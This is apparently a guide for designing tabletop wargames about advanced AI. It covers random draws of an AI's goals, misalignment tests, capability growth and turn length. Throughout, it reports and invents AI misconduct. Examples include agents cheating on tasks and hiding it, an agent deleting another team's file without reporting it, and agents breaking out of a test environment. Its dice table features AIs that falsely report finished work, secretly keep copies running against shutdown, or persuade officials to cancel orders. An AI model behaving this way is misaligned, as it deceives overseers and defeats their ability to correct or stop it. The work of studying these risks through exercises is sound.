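The goals that can be drawn in the AI Futures Project's games include mixtures of good and bad, and Adler's AI had one of these mixtures. In another of the project's games, the Trump administration took over the leading American lab. The lab's AI then refused to help build more capable systems until people it trusted were in charge, although it was still willing to sabotage China's progress.

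It is hard to say whether that AI was misaligned. It defied the people running the lab, but it may have been doing what its original developers wanted. A card marked "misaligned" or "aligned" would require choosing one answer and give the AI player very little guidance on how to behave.

Current AI systems also vary in how often they misbehave. Gray Swan, an AI security startup, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest rate was 62.8 per cent, for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file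 that another team was still using and did not report it.

A yes-or-no label would hide nearly all of this variation. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cyber tasks and all five cheated. A game that counted any cheating as misalignment would give all five the same label, and would treat a model that cheats once in a hundred runs the same as one that cheats in most of them.

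An AI can start a loss-of-control crisis just by cheating on a task, without planning a takeover. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). A designer could base a whole exercise on an AI that cheats like this but has no wish to survive or rule.

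One number may not be enough to describe an AI's conduct, either. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, scores each case separately for overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). Of these, 25 involve both. The distinction matters in a game because players can see and argue with an AI that overreaches openly, but they have to look for one that hides what it does.

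This invented table for the shutdown exercise uses one six-sided die:

| Roll | What the AI is like | What it does if the government orders a shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sound: does what people ask and reports its own mistakes | Complies |
| 2 or 3 | Cuts corners: cheats when a task is hard and the checks are weak | Complies, but may say it has finished when it hasn't |
| 4 | Principled: follows its developer's published principles, even against the lab's current leaders | Refuses openly if it thinks patients will die |
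| 5 | Self-preserving: helpful unless its own survival is at stake | Agrees, but keeps a copy running elsewhere |
| 6 | Power-seeking: wants influence, but has ethical limits | Persuades officials to withdraw the order |

Each row gives the AI player something different to do, and only a 5 or a 6 produces an AI that secretly works against the order. The table could also include worse results. A reader of Mowshowitz's account points out that some defeats are worse than others, such as when the AIs are spiteful or prone to fighting each other. Those results would suit an exercise about what to do once the humans can no longer win.

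An AI's conduct can also change during play. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments in which AI agents could see their teammates' work. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected, so catching the cheat didn't solve the problem. A designer could represent this with a simple rule that a sound copy of the model moves to the "cuts corners" row if it sees another copy cutting corners. This gives the lab a reason to separate its copies quickly. Vaid's agents were only cheating to pass automated checks, so the experiments don't support a rule that turns sound copies into power-seeking ones.

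### Letting safety work change the odds

If the AI's values are drawn at the start with fixed odds, the players can't make it safer afterwards, only discover what it is like and respond. This suits a scenario that begins after training has finished, like the shutdown exercise, but it is a poor way to study whether labs invest enough in safety. Mowshowitz, playing the head of OpenAI, didn't pay more attention to alignment because he judged that the real one wouldn't have. Someone tried to raise alignment concerns with the President, but that player was busy with geopolitics. Because the AI's values were already decided, this neglect couldn't make them worse.

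The alternative is to roll when a lab finishes training a model, with odds that depend on what the lab has done. Suppose a new model starts with a 60 per cent chance of being misaligned, and each research team that spends a round on safety lowers this by 4 percentage points. A lab that assigns two teams for four rounds gets the chance down to 28 per cent. A rival that assigns nobody stays at 60. If both labs release their models and the rolls are independent, there is a 71 per cent chance that at least one model is misaligned. If the rival had made the same effort, this would fall to 48 per cent. The careful lab therefore has a strong reason to spend some of its time persuading the rival to be careful too. (All these numbers are invented.)

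Someone in the game has to do the work that lowers the odds of misalignment. *AGI development role playing game*, an account of a volunteer version of *Intelligence Rising*, lists the AI alignment community as a group alongside two governments and two companies, with its own goals, resources and weaknesses. If the rules let that group lower the odds, the labs have a reason to bargain with it. Otherwise, its members can do little except warn people.

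The objection to this mechanism is that it assumes safety work succeeds at a steady, known rate. People who have taken part in or read about these exercises disagree about how hard alignment is. Some suspect it might be practically impossible for any ordinary intelligence, while others think a machine slightly smarter than humans might solve it. A designer can avoid taking sides by secretly drawing the difficulty at random. Each round of a team's work might lower the chance of misalignment by 6 percentage points if alignment is easy, 4 if it is moderately hard, and nothing if it is very hard. After eight rounds of work, the careful lab's chance of misalignment would be 12, 28 or 60 per cent, and its players wouldn't know which. That is closer to the position of a real lab, which can't measure how much danger its safety researchers have removed.

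The designer also needs a rule for successors, because AI systems help to train later ones. If a misaligned model does most of the work on the next model, it is hard to justify a new roll with good odds of alignment. It would be more consistent for the successor to inherit the old model's goals. Even an obedient AI can become a problem. The participant in "Plan A" and "Optimal China" warns that a persuasive AI can get people to rewrite its published principles to match its own values, and it can then pursue those values just by following the principles.

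### Deciding when a lab deploys the system

The facilitator can also wait to decide until a lab deploys the system, as in *Intelligence Rising*. The facilitator then has no secret to keep for several hours and can take into account everything the players have done, including things that no rule anticipated. But deciding this late means choosing the ending when everyone can see what each answer would lead to. The facilitator should therefore write down the odds and the reasons for them before the lab commits to deployment, and then roll the dice in front of the players.

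Players can test the AI even if the control cell won't decide whether it is misaligned until deployment. The control cell rolls for the test result first, then uses that result to adjust the odds of misalignment at deployment. Suppose the chance of misalignment is 50 per cent, and the test would flag 60 per cent of misaligned systems and 10 per cent of aligned ones. Overall, it would flag 35 per cent of systems, so the control cell announces a warning on a percentile roll of 35 or less. If the lab still deploys the model, the chance of misalignment is about 86 per cent after a warning and 31 per cent after a clean result. The overall odds are the same as if the control cell had rolled for misalignment at the start.

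This doesn't work well with an AI player, who needs to know from the first round whether to be hiding something.

The game designer who played the Berkeley test of *The Endgame* suggests that every new model should earn money for its lab but also carry some risk of being dangerous. If each model has a separate 15 per cent risk, a lab that releases four has a 48 per cent chance of producing at least one dangerous model. Separate rolls may be too generous to the lab, though, because a flaw in its training method would probably affect all four.

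### How players can find out

A test for misalignment should give players evidence without giving them the answer. The lab's head of research or the embedded evaluator chooses to run the test, and the control cell rolls percentile dice privately. If the test detects 60% of misaligned AIs and wrongly flags 10% of aligned ones, a misaligned AI triggers a warning on a roll of 60 or less, and an aligned one on a roll of 10 or less. The control cell tells players only whether the result was "warning" or "clean".

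Suppose that 50 of 100 systems are misaligned. The test flags 30 of these and misses 20. It also wrongly flags five of the 50 sound systems and clears the other 45. Of the 65 systems with clean results, 20, or about 31 per cent, are misaligned, so players who relax completely after a clean result are making a serious mistake.

The same result means different things to people who started with different beliefs:

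| Chance of misalignment before the test | After a clean result | After a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 40% |
| 33% | 18% | 75% |
| 50% | 31% | 86% |
| 90% | 80% | 98% |

A lab executive might initially put the chance that the AI is misaligned at 10 per cent, while an evaluator puts it at 90 per cent. Both could reason correctly about a warning and keep disagreeing afterwards, because the executive would still think the AI was more likely to be aligned.

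Repeating the test helps only if the second test can catch what the first one missed. If the two tests are independent, a second clean result lowers the chance that the AI is misaligned from 31 to about 16 per cent. If both look for the same behaviour, the chance might stay close to 31 per cent. The American labs in "Optimal China" missed a power-seeking AI because they tested mainly for flagrant misbehaviour. The participant who described the game says that, as far as they know, no good tests exist for power-seeking or persuasion, because it is hard to build realistic situations in which to observe them.

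If a test flags a misaligned AI no more often than an aligned one, a player who saw a 50 per cent chance of misalignment before a clean result should still see a 50 per cent chance after it. The designer can represent this by giving each kind of AI its own detection rate. In the six-row draw, for example, a standard test might catch 60 per cent of AIs that cut corners, 30 per cent of self-preserving ones and 10 per cent of power-seeking ones. Another test, which uses up one of the lab's two actions, could be better at finding the last two kinds, so players have to think about what they are testing for.

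Asking the AI directly whether it is misaligned should provide very little evidence. Constantin reports that most of the five models in the British tests wouldn't admit to cheating when asked. Detection rates should probably also fall as the AI improves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. If the catch rate in the game drops from 60 to 20 per cent by the final round, a clean result in that round lowers a 50 per cent chance of misalignment only to 47 per cent. Players who still trust the test as much as they did in the first round will be overconfident.

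### What randomness costs

An organiser who leaves the AI's goals to chance may not get the crisis they planned for. In the six-row draw, one roll in three produces an AI that secretly resists a shutdown, so there is about a 20 per cent chance that four runs would include no such AI. If those runs each lasted a full day, the organiser could use 384 hours of participants' time without seeing how officials deal with hidden resistance. The organiser would need eight runs for a better than 95 per cent chance of getting at least one AI that resists.

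Random draws can also distort a comparison. Suppose two runs include a law that authorises a shutdown and two don't. About one time in ten, the AI will be secretly resisting in both runs with the law and neither run without it, or the reverse. The draw would then make the law look much more harmful or helpful than it is.

Sealed envelopes fix both problems. For four runs, the organiser can prepare two envelopes with a resisting AI and two without, then assign one of each kind to each side of the comparison. The order within each side is random, so players still can't predict whether the AI will resist. This raises the share of runs with a resisting AI from a third to a half, which is fine because the mix should depend on what the organiser wants to learn and doesn't have to match anyone's estimate of the real danger.

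Someone who can run only one session should usually choose the AI's goals, unless the aim is to see how players cope with not knowing them. In that case, an aligned AI is also a good result. Mowshowitz came away thinking that people also need to avoid turning wins into losses, and players can practise that only if the AI is sometimes aligned.

### Who chooses the odds

Choosing the AI's alignment at random requires odds, and there are no agreed ones. Mowshowitz considers a misaligned AI far more likely than the one in that game. In another exercise, the AI followed its published principles but also had a short-sighted tendency to cheat, and a participant thought this starting mix was optimistic and the game unrealistic. Another designer could sincerely think that most systems will turn out fine. A reader of Mowshowitz's account likes the idea of rolling dice for disputed assumptions. Dice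 allow several outcomes, but the designer still has to decide whether an aligned AI comes up one time in six or five times in six.

Data on today's systems can't settle whether the AI in an exercise should be misaligned. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents and rates 3.4 per cent of them as severe. Designers can't use that figure as the chance that the AI in their game is dangerous, because it is a share of unverified complaints, not of AI systems. Gray Swan's figures are much better evidence of how often particular models cheat, but cheating in 8 per cent of runs doesn't imply an 8 per cent chance that a model has escape as a goal.

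At a minimum, the organiser should publish the table alongside the results. This takes little effort and lets readers see that the odds were an assumption.

The organiser can also let the players set the odds that the AI is misaligned. Before the draw, each player privately writes down an estimate, and the control cell uses the median. The estimates are also useful in themselves, particularly if players revise them after each test. A group whose estimate falls from 50 per cent to 5 after one clean result has trusted the test far too much. As in a matrix game, though, the odds then depend on who attends, and a group that thinks misalignment is unlikely may never face a misaligned AI.

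The organiser can avoid setting odds on whether the AI is misaligned by running the exercise with an aligned AI and again with a misaligned one, preferably several times each, and reporting the results separately. Suppose the humans keep control in 90 per cent of the runs with an aligned AI and 30 per cent of the runs with a misaligned one. A reader who puts the chance of misalignment at 10 per cent would then expect the humans to keep control 84 per cent of the time, and a reader who puts it at 80 per cent would expect 42 per cent.

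Even one run of each full branch takes 192 hours of participants' time. If the game leaves the decision until deployment, the organiser can run everything up to that point once and then run the final round twice, which adds only 45 minutes to the day. Players will know how the first ending went before they start the second, so they should write down their plans for both beforehand.

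## Deciding how fast AI capabilities grow and what they can do

The designer has to decide what the AI can do when play begins, how quickly that changes, and what each new ability allows, because these choices affect how hard the AI is to control. If an AI secretly resists a shutdown, players can manage it if all it can do is write software, but they may be unable to stop it if it can out-argue every official in the government.

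If a shutdown exercise covers only a few weeks, the lab's model can stay as capable as it was at the start. Capability growth matters when the exercise covers months or years, or when players are supposed to influence how quickly AI improves. Designers have represented it with technology trees, timetables based on forecasts, and announced jumps in capability.

### Technology trees and research dice

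Teams in *Intelligence Rising* work through a technology tree, where some discoveries unlock others. They roll one die for each unit of AI talent they assign to a project. Avin and colleagues also let players' actions change how much talent each team has.

Suppose, for illustration, that each researcher adds one die to a project, which succeeds if at least one die shows a six. The chance of success is 17 per cent with one die, 42 per cent with three and 67 per cent with six. The first researcher adds 17 percentage points but the sixth adds only 7, so putting everyone on the same project becomes less worthwhile as the number of researchers grows.

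This rule may unintentionally favour spreading researchers across projects. A lab that puts six researchers on one project has a 67 per cent chance of a breakthrough. If it puts three on each of two projects, it has the same 67 per cent chance of at least one breakthrough and an 18 per cent chance of two. Spreading out is therefore always at least as good, and players would learn that concentrating researchers has no advantage. Requiring two sixes for a breakthrough reverses this. Six researchers on one project then succeed 26 per cent of the time, while two groups of three have only a 14 per cent chance of any success.

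The number of steps on the tree matters even more. If AGI is four steps away and a lab rolls six dice every turn, it has a 20 per cent chance of reaching it in a four-turn game. If four labs do this independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 58 per cent. Adding a fifth step would make AGI impossible in that game, because each lab can complete only one step per turn. A designer who wants AGI to be possible but not certain should work out these odds before drawing the tree.

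Research dice also tend to understate how much AI could speed up research. If a lab's new AI doubles its dice from three to six, its chance of a breakthrough rises from 42 to 67 per cent, which is less than double. A simple fix is to count each six rolled as one step. Doubling the dice then doubles the lab's average progress, from half a step per turn to a full step.

In almost all of their games, Avin and colleagues saw players put all the resources they could spare into ever more advanced technologies, even when earlier advances had proved destabilising. Real labs may well behave like this. But a technology tree that leads only towards more powerful AI gives players little else to research, so the designer should add a branch for safety or monitoring if restraint is meant to be a serious option. Some players also invented products that weren't in the rules. The facilitator can give such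 an invention the same requirements and odds as the most similar product on the tree.

### Forecast timetables and research speed

The AI Futures Project instead starts its exercise from a forecast, the *AI 2027* scenario. According to its *About Us* page, the exercise begins in April 2027 of the scenario, just after an American company has built a superhuman coder. Such an AI does the coding involved in AI research at least as well as the best human, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. In the game that Adler played, the AI's abilities then rose at the pace of the forecast.

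Players can change that pace. The humans in "Plan A", for example, did so by pausing development. Still, most runs end with superintelligence.

The timetable comes from *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which assumes that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and that labs get no additional computing power for training. It gives each milestone a date and a research speed multiplier, which is how much faster AI software improves with AI's help than without it.

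| Milestone | Median date | 80% range | Research speed multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | Assumed | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | March 2027 to March 2028 | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | May 2027 to 2034 | 250 |
| Superintelligence in every field | April 2028 | June 2027 to after 2100 | 2,000 |

A multiplier of 5 means that one week of research achieves what would otherwise take five weeks. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster. The overall multiplier is much lower because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish, discuss the results and decide what to try next.

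The ranges are so wide that the median dates are only one possible timetable. A superintelligent AI researcher could plausibly arrive anywhere from two months to seven years after the superhuman coder. The project has since replaced this forecast with a new model, but the multiplier is still useful to game designers because it turns a vague idea like "AI is speeding up research" into something the control cell can calculate.

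Suppose each turn represents three months, and a lab's multiplier starts at 1 and doubles every turn. The lab makes 3 months of progress in the first turn, then 6, 12 and 24. In four turns, which represent 12 months, it makes 45 months of progress, more than half of it in the last turn.

The designer has to decide what causes the multiplier to rise. If it follows the calendar, a lab that pauses for the first turn can still work at 2, 4 and 8 times normal speed afterwards. It ends the year with 42 months of progress, so the pause barely sets it back. This makes no sense, because the lab would be benefiting from AI systems it hadn't built.

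Tying the multiplier to the lab's own progress works better. In this example, it would reach 2 when the lab has accumulated 3 months of progress, 4 at 9 months and 8 at 21 months. A lab that pauses for the first turn then starts the second at normal speed and ends the year with only 21 months of progress. Players considering a pause would have to account for how much progress they would really lose, and would probably want their rivals to pause too.

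### Announced jumps

The simplest option is for the organiser to announce that AI has improved. Sentient Futures did this in its September 2025 wargame for animal welfare leaders. It adapted the game from the AI Futures Project's exercise and ran it over four rounds. After the second round, the organisers announced that American labs had developed AGI.

The announcement changed which tactics worked. Earlier in the game, animal rights advocates had organised a strike by vegan employees at a major AI company over the use of its technology in animal farming. The strike succeeded briefly. Once the company had AGI, it could replace the strikers, and the US government ordered it to fire them.

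This is a useful warning for any campaign that relies on AI workers striking. But the result also depends on a separate assumption about how quickly a company can replace people with AGI. If the organisers had said this would take a year, the strikers would have kept their bargaining power for longer.

Players also need to know what the announced system can do. Several teams in the wargame tried to use AI tools for purposes they weren't built for, such as targeting advocacy campaigns with software for modelling alternative proteins. The organisers put this down to confusion between AGI and narrow AI, which is designed for a particular task.

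A short card can prevent this confusion. An invented example might read: "The lab's new model can do any office job as well as a skilled professional. It can't reliably control robots. The lab has enough computing power for 50,000 copies, and only the lab and the US government can use them." Players can work out from this that the lab could replace its own staff but not a whole country's workforce.

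An announced jump takes almost no work to run and can be the same in every session, so it suits comparisons between policies. However, players who learn that AGI has arrived regardless of what they did may conclude that nobody can influence AI development. The organiser could make the timing depend on the players' choices, so that AGI arrives after the third round if the leading labs have agreed to slow down and after the second if they haven't.

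### Lost computing power and stolen models

A growth rule should also cover events that suddenly change who can build or run advanced AI. In "Optimal China", conventional missile strikes destroyed data centres and with them much of the world's computing power. Taiwan then became even more important, because a month of its chip production was now a larger share of what remained. If the world had 100 units of computing power and Taiwan added 3 a month, for instance, losing 60 units would raise a month's production from 3 to 7.5 per cent of the total. The participant who described the game notes that something similar could happen without an attack, if somebody invented a much more efficient kind of AI that needed new chips.

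The control cell could rule that a lab with half its computing power makes half as much progress. If the lab whose multiplier rises with its own progress loses half its computing power at the start of the third turn, it makes 6 months of progress in that turn instead of 12. That isn't enough to raise its multiplier, so it makes only 6 more in the fourth. It ends the year with 21 months of progress, the same as if it had paused for a whole turn.

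Halving progress may be too harsh. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts that a shortage of computing power for experiments will hold back labs that have automated their coding. But Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thinks labs with vast amounts of AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments. A designer who agrees could reduce progress by a third instead.

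Theft works differently because the victim keeps its model. Suppose that after two turns the leading lab has made 9 months of progress and a rival with half as much computing power has made 3. If the rival steals the leader's model, it also has 9 months of progress and can use the model to speed up its own research. After the third turn, the leader has 21 months and the rival has 15, instead of the 6 it would have had without the theft. The theft therefore reduces the leader's advantage from 15 months to 6, although the rival still progresses more slowly because it has less computing power.

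Theft also becomes more valuable as research speeds up. When the multiplier is 25, a lab that is one month ahead has a lead equal to about two years of research without AI, and a rival can erase that lead overnight by theft.

The AI itself may affect whether a theft succeeds. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026) is a fictional scenario in which a misaligned AI working on its lab's cybersecurity deliberately lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. The adjudicator should therefore check whether the model is guarding itself before setting the odds of a theft. If it is, and another copy would serve its hidden goals, the lab's defences may do very little to stop the theft.

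### What a new capability allows

If an exercise measures AI progress in months, it also needs rules for what that progress lets the AI do. A designer can give the AI a bonus on its dice rolls, unlock new actions, or set up tiers of ability that eventually make it almost unstoppable.

A bonus is the easiest option to add to an existing game. In Mouat's two-dice method, an action with evenly balanced arguments succeeds 58 per cent of the time. If each level of hacking skill adds 1 to the roll, the chance rises to 72, 83, 92 and then 97 per cent. Each level adds less than the one before, so a very superhuman hacker is barely better than a slightly superhuman one. Giving skilled defenders their own bonus would leave the AI more room to improve. A bonus also doesn't stop a weak AI from attempting something absurd and getting lucky.

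Unlocked actions solve that problem. An AI player could have cards for hacking a bank or running a factory, similar to the product cards in *Intelligence Rising*, so that everyone who can see the cards knows what the AI can do. But an AI that can do only what is on its cards is limited by the designer's imagination, which is especially awkward if the AI is supposed to be smarter than the designer. It would be better for the cards to describe types of action, such as "break into a well-defended network", and leave the details to the player.

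Each higher tier gives the AI new actions and better odds of success. The game designer who played the Berkeley test of *The Endgame* imagines that an AI at around the sixth tier would be virtually unstoppable unless the entire world dropped everything to fight it, and perhaps even then. The designer also thinks starting the AI and humanity on equal terms would be boring and unrealistic, because AI would defeat humanity slowly at first and then suddenly.

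The spacing of the tiers can produce this effect without any special rules. Suppose the AI gains a tier for every 30 months of progress, and its lab's research speed doubles every three-month turn. The AI gains no tiers in the first three turns, one in the fourth, two in the fifth and three in the sixth. Players who judge the danger by the first half of the game will be badly unprepared for the second.

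But "virtually unstoppable" is the designer's assumption, and it can mean that players' last decisions no longer affect the outcome. The designer should write down what could still defeat an AI at the top tier, such as every government shutting down its largest data centres in the same turn. If nothing could, the organiser should end play when the AI reaches that tier and use the remaining time for the debrief.

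A single overall tier may also hide important differences between skills. *Takeoff Forecast* mainly tracks how good AI is at AI research, and the newer AI Futures Model translates research ability into general ability only very roughly. An AI that can improve its own code may be no better than a competent lobbyist at changing a politician's mind. With little extra work, designers can give research, hacking and persuasion separate tiers that each rise at their own speed.

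Even a skill far beyond human level speeds up only the part of a job that depends on it. Suppose hospitals in the shutdown exercise need ten weeks to replace the lab's model, four to write software and six to train staff. An AI that writes software 100 times faster would finish the software in about seven hours, but the hospitals would still need six weeks to train staff. When players announce that a superhuman AI will solve a problem immediately, the adjudicator should ask which part of the work must still wait for people, construction or experiments.

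### Ruling on superhuman persuasion

Persuasion is the hardest skill to adjudicate, because the AI's targets include the other players. If the AI tries to persuade the President to cancel a shutdown order, the player in that role can simply refuse. In a matrix game, players settle such requests by talking to each other. But the person playing the AI isn't superhumanly persuasive, so relying on conversation alone makes the AI too weak.

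Rolling dice to decide whether the President gives in takes the most important decision in the exercise away from the player, and the organiser learns nothing about how a real official might respond. The result also depends entirely on the odds somebody chose.

How persuasive the AIs are can change the game enormously. In the AI Futures Project's games, the AIs that took over early by persuasion used any conflict between humans to advance their own goals, although a participant doubted that real AIs would be so persuasive. The project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* lists a larger role for persuasion among the assumptions that differ from *AI 2027*. A takeover by persuasion in any of these stories is therefore weak evidence that one could happen in reality, but it can still show which relationships an AI would try to exploit.

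A reasonable compromise is to roll dice for characters nobody plays and use conversation for those who have a player. Information and access can give the AI its advantage with players. For example, the control cell could tell the AI player what the President is most worried about, or let the AI player write the summary of the evidence that the President reads before deciding. The President's player can still say no, but is in the same position as a real president who relies on an AI adviser.

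When the AI player tries to persuade a character nobody is playing, the adjudicator should ask the player to name something that character already wants or fears. For example, the misaligned AI in the scenario contacts the leaders of several dozen countries, tells them that the United States shut it down for refusing to be a tool of American dominance, and offers to help them keep up. Many of these leaders already fear that the United States will leave them behind, so the AI needs to change their minds very little. The adjudicator should give an appeal like that good odds even if the AI is only as persuasive as a skilled diplomat.

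The number of conversations matters as well as their quality. Suppose an AI has only a 10 per cent chance of persuading any one official to delay a shutdown. If it approaches 20 officials separately, it has an 88 per cent chance of persuading at least one. But if each conversation carries a 5 per cent risk that the official reports it, there is a 64 per cent chance of at least one report. These odds are invented and treat the officials as independent, although real colleagues would talk to each other. The risk of being reported means the AI player has to choose between speed and secrecy, and the human players have a fair chance of noticing the AI's efforts.

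If an AI wins mainly by persuasion, the organiser should replay the decisive turns with the AI no more persuasive than a very good human adviser. If it still wins, it has probably found a weakness in the humans' plan, but if it loses, it may have won the first time because of a rule that made it too persuasive.

### Running slow and fast settings

Experts disagree widely about how fast AI will improve. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland gives a median of two years between an AI that can automate all of a lab's coding and superintelligence, but puts the 80th percentile at about ten years. In a game with three-month turns, the first would take 8 turns and the second about 40. Lifland considers slower takeoffs plausible but harder to analyse, and less pressing because people would have time to respond later. That may be a sensible way to choose research topics, but if every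 exercise designer follows it, officials will practise only for fast takeoffs.

The modelling behind these forecasts also depends heavily on judgement. The AI Futures Project says only some of its model's inputs are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. With Lifland's inputs, the model gave a 43 per cent chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence in under three years. Lifland raised this to 60 per cent, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production and the wider economy. In some simulations the takeoff lasts only months, while in others it stalls until labs get more computing power.

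Even the starting multiplier is uncertain. Many AI researchers say that AI already speeds up their work, but the AI Futures Project thinks it is unclear by how much. In the AXRP interview, Lifland said that *AI 2027* had AI speeding up software progress by a factor of 1.5 by early 2026. If a designer doubles the multiplier every three months, starting at 1.5 instead of 1 brings about 68 months of progress in a year of play instead of 45.

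Estimates of when AGI will arrive vary even more. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics gave a median date of 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition of AGI, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have suggested dates like 2027 and 2028.

The date when takeoff begins matters less to an exercise than the speed of takeoff. Kokotajlo's median forecast for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and a scenario tied to either date would have quickly become outdated. The introduction to *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* argues that its story depends more on the speed of takeoff than on the year, and many of the same dynamics would appear in 2030 or 2035. Designers can therefore label the turns "month 3" and "month 6" and focus on the growth rate.

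The table below applies three growth rates to the same 18 months of game time. Research speed stays constant in the slow setting, rises by half each turn in the middle one and doubles in the fast one. The AI gains a tier for every 30 months of progress. (All the settings are invented.)

| Turn | Slow: total months of progress | Middle: total months of progress | Fast: total months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
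| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| 3 | 9 | 14 | 21 |
| 4 | 12 | 24 | 45 (tier 1) |
| 5 | 15 | 40 (tier 1) | 93 (tier 3) |
| 6 | 18 | 62 (tier 2) | 189 (tier 6) |

The three settings look similar for the first two turns. By the sixth, the AI in the slow setting hasn't gained a tier, while the AI in the fast setting is almost unstoppable. A designer who ran only one of these games could easily mistake an effect of the growth rate for a finding about whether humans can keep control.

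It is therefore best to run at least the slow and fast settings, keeping the roles and the AI's goals the same. The organiser can then look for decisions that help in both. For instance, a tested plan for shutting down a model might help at any speed, while a treaty that takes a year to negotiate might work only in the slow setting. If the AI escapes in both, slower progress alone was not enough to prevent it.

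Changing how fast capabilities grow should be easy if the designer plans for it. Lifland recalls in the AXRP interview that making the takeoff in *AI 2027* twice as fast or slow would have required a lot of rewriting, so the team made few such changes. A game designer can avoid this rewriting by keeping the growth rate in one table and writing news reports that refer to the AI's tier instead of the date.

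An organiser with time for only one session can keep the players uncertain about the speed. The control cell could start with the fast setting and secretly roll a die before each turn from the third onwards. On a 1, the labs run out of easy improvements and research speed stops rising for the rest of the game. In a six-turn game, there is a 52 per cent chance of this happening. Players who see progress slow then have to decide whether the danger has passed or a rival is hiding its latest results.

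## Setting the length of turns and the speed of the clock

The control cell can use a growth rate to calculate how much AI improves in a month, but it also has to decide how many months pass during each turn. If a turn represents three months, players get four chances per simulated year to respond to changes in the AI. If a turn represents a week, they get 52, but an exercise that lasts an afternoon may end before the AI improves.

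### The clocks in use

A clock's compression ratio is game time divided by real time. Adler played half-hour rounds that each represented a few months. Three months is about 131,000 minutes, so playing it in 30 minutes gives a ratio of about 4,400 to 1. The *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, uses the same AI Futures Project game. Its turns also take about 30 minutes, but each covers one to three months.

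Contrary Research's *Contrary Sim*, a game for five teams in which a language model rules on every action, runs much faster. Each round covers about six months and has a 30-second briefing, then two minutes each for open discussion, private deals and written orders. That adds up to six and a half minutes, plus the time the model takes to make its rulings.

| Exercise | Turns | Game time per turn | Approximate compression |
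|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, Montréal version | Up to 8 | 1–3 months | 1,500–4,400 to 1 |
| *Intelligence Rising*, original version | 4–8 | 1 or 2 years | 8,800 or 17,500 to 1, if a turn takes an hour |
| *Intelligence Rising*, a volunteer version | 5 | 3 years | 26,000 to 1, if a turn takes an hour |
| RAND's Day After AGI | 2 | One meeting, with a week between meetings | 1 to 1 during the meetings |
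| *Contrary Sim* | 6 | About 6 months | 40,000 to 1 |
| National Security Institute's Arctic crisis | 5 | About 5 hours | 10 to 1, if a turn takes 30 minutes |

The turns should add up to the period the exercise covers. In the rules of *Contrary Sim*, six rounds run from mid-2026 to mid-2028, but six rounds of six months would last three years. A team planning a two-year project needs to know whether the game covers two years or three.

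### What players miss on each clock

Long turns give institutions time to act. In two years, a legislature can pass a law, a company can build a data centre and voters can replace the government. Gruetzemacher and colleagues include a US election in their exercise every second turn, so an international agreement may have to survive a change of president.

A ten-day crisis takes up only about 1 per cent of a turn that represents two years. If the turn takes an hour to play, the crisis lasts 49 seconds. The players might hear that a model escaped and that its lab recovered it, but nobody would have had to decide whether to cut off the hospitals that relied on the model.

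Long turns can also make governments look slower than they are. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that government policy in their games was usually slow and reactive. In one illustration, global stability starts at 7 out of 10 and drops to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. Turn length probably explains some of the slowness, because a team with two policy actions per turn can take only eight in eight years. Turn length doesn't explain why some government players were still working on misinformation and data governance when companies were already pursuing the most advanced AI in the game.

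Short turns show the crisis itself, but leave no time for a new law, treaty or factory. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members. Over two turns, they dealt with criminals using a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks, then with a freely available rival model that had few safeguards. International negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis, and participants wanted agreements that could take effect quickly. This finding is plausible, but a two-turn exercise was unlikely to produce a different one. To test whether such an agreement would work, an organiser needs turns long enough for players to negotiate one and then break it.

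Compression also makes discussion use up more game time. The European officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they were in one. Ten minutes of argument takes up ten minutes of game time at RAND's pace, but a month at 4,400 to 1. An observer of the faster game could easily conclude that governments talk while disaster unfolds, when the players were having a normal conversation. The control cell can avoid this by dating each team's orders to the start of the turn, however long the team took to agree on them.

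### When the AI acts many times and the government meets once

No single turn length works for takeoff. Suppose a committee of ministers meets once a week and an AI agent needs an hour for each task. The agent can finish 168 tasks between meetings, and a thousand copies can finish 168,000. A game that gives the government and the AI two actions each per turn hides this difference.

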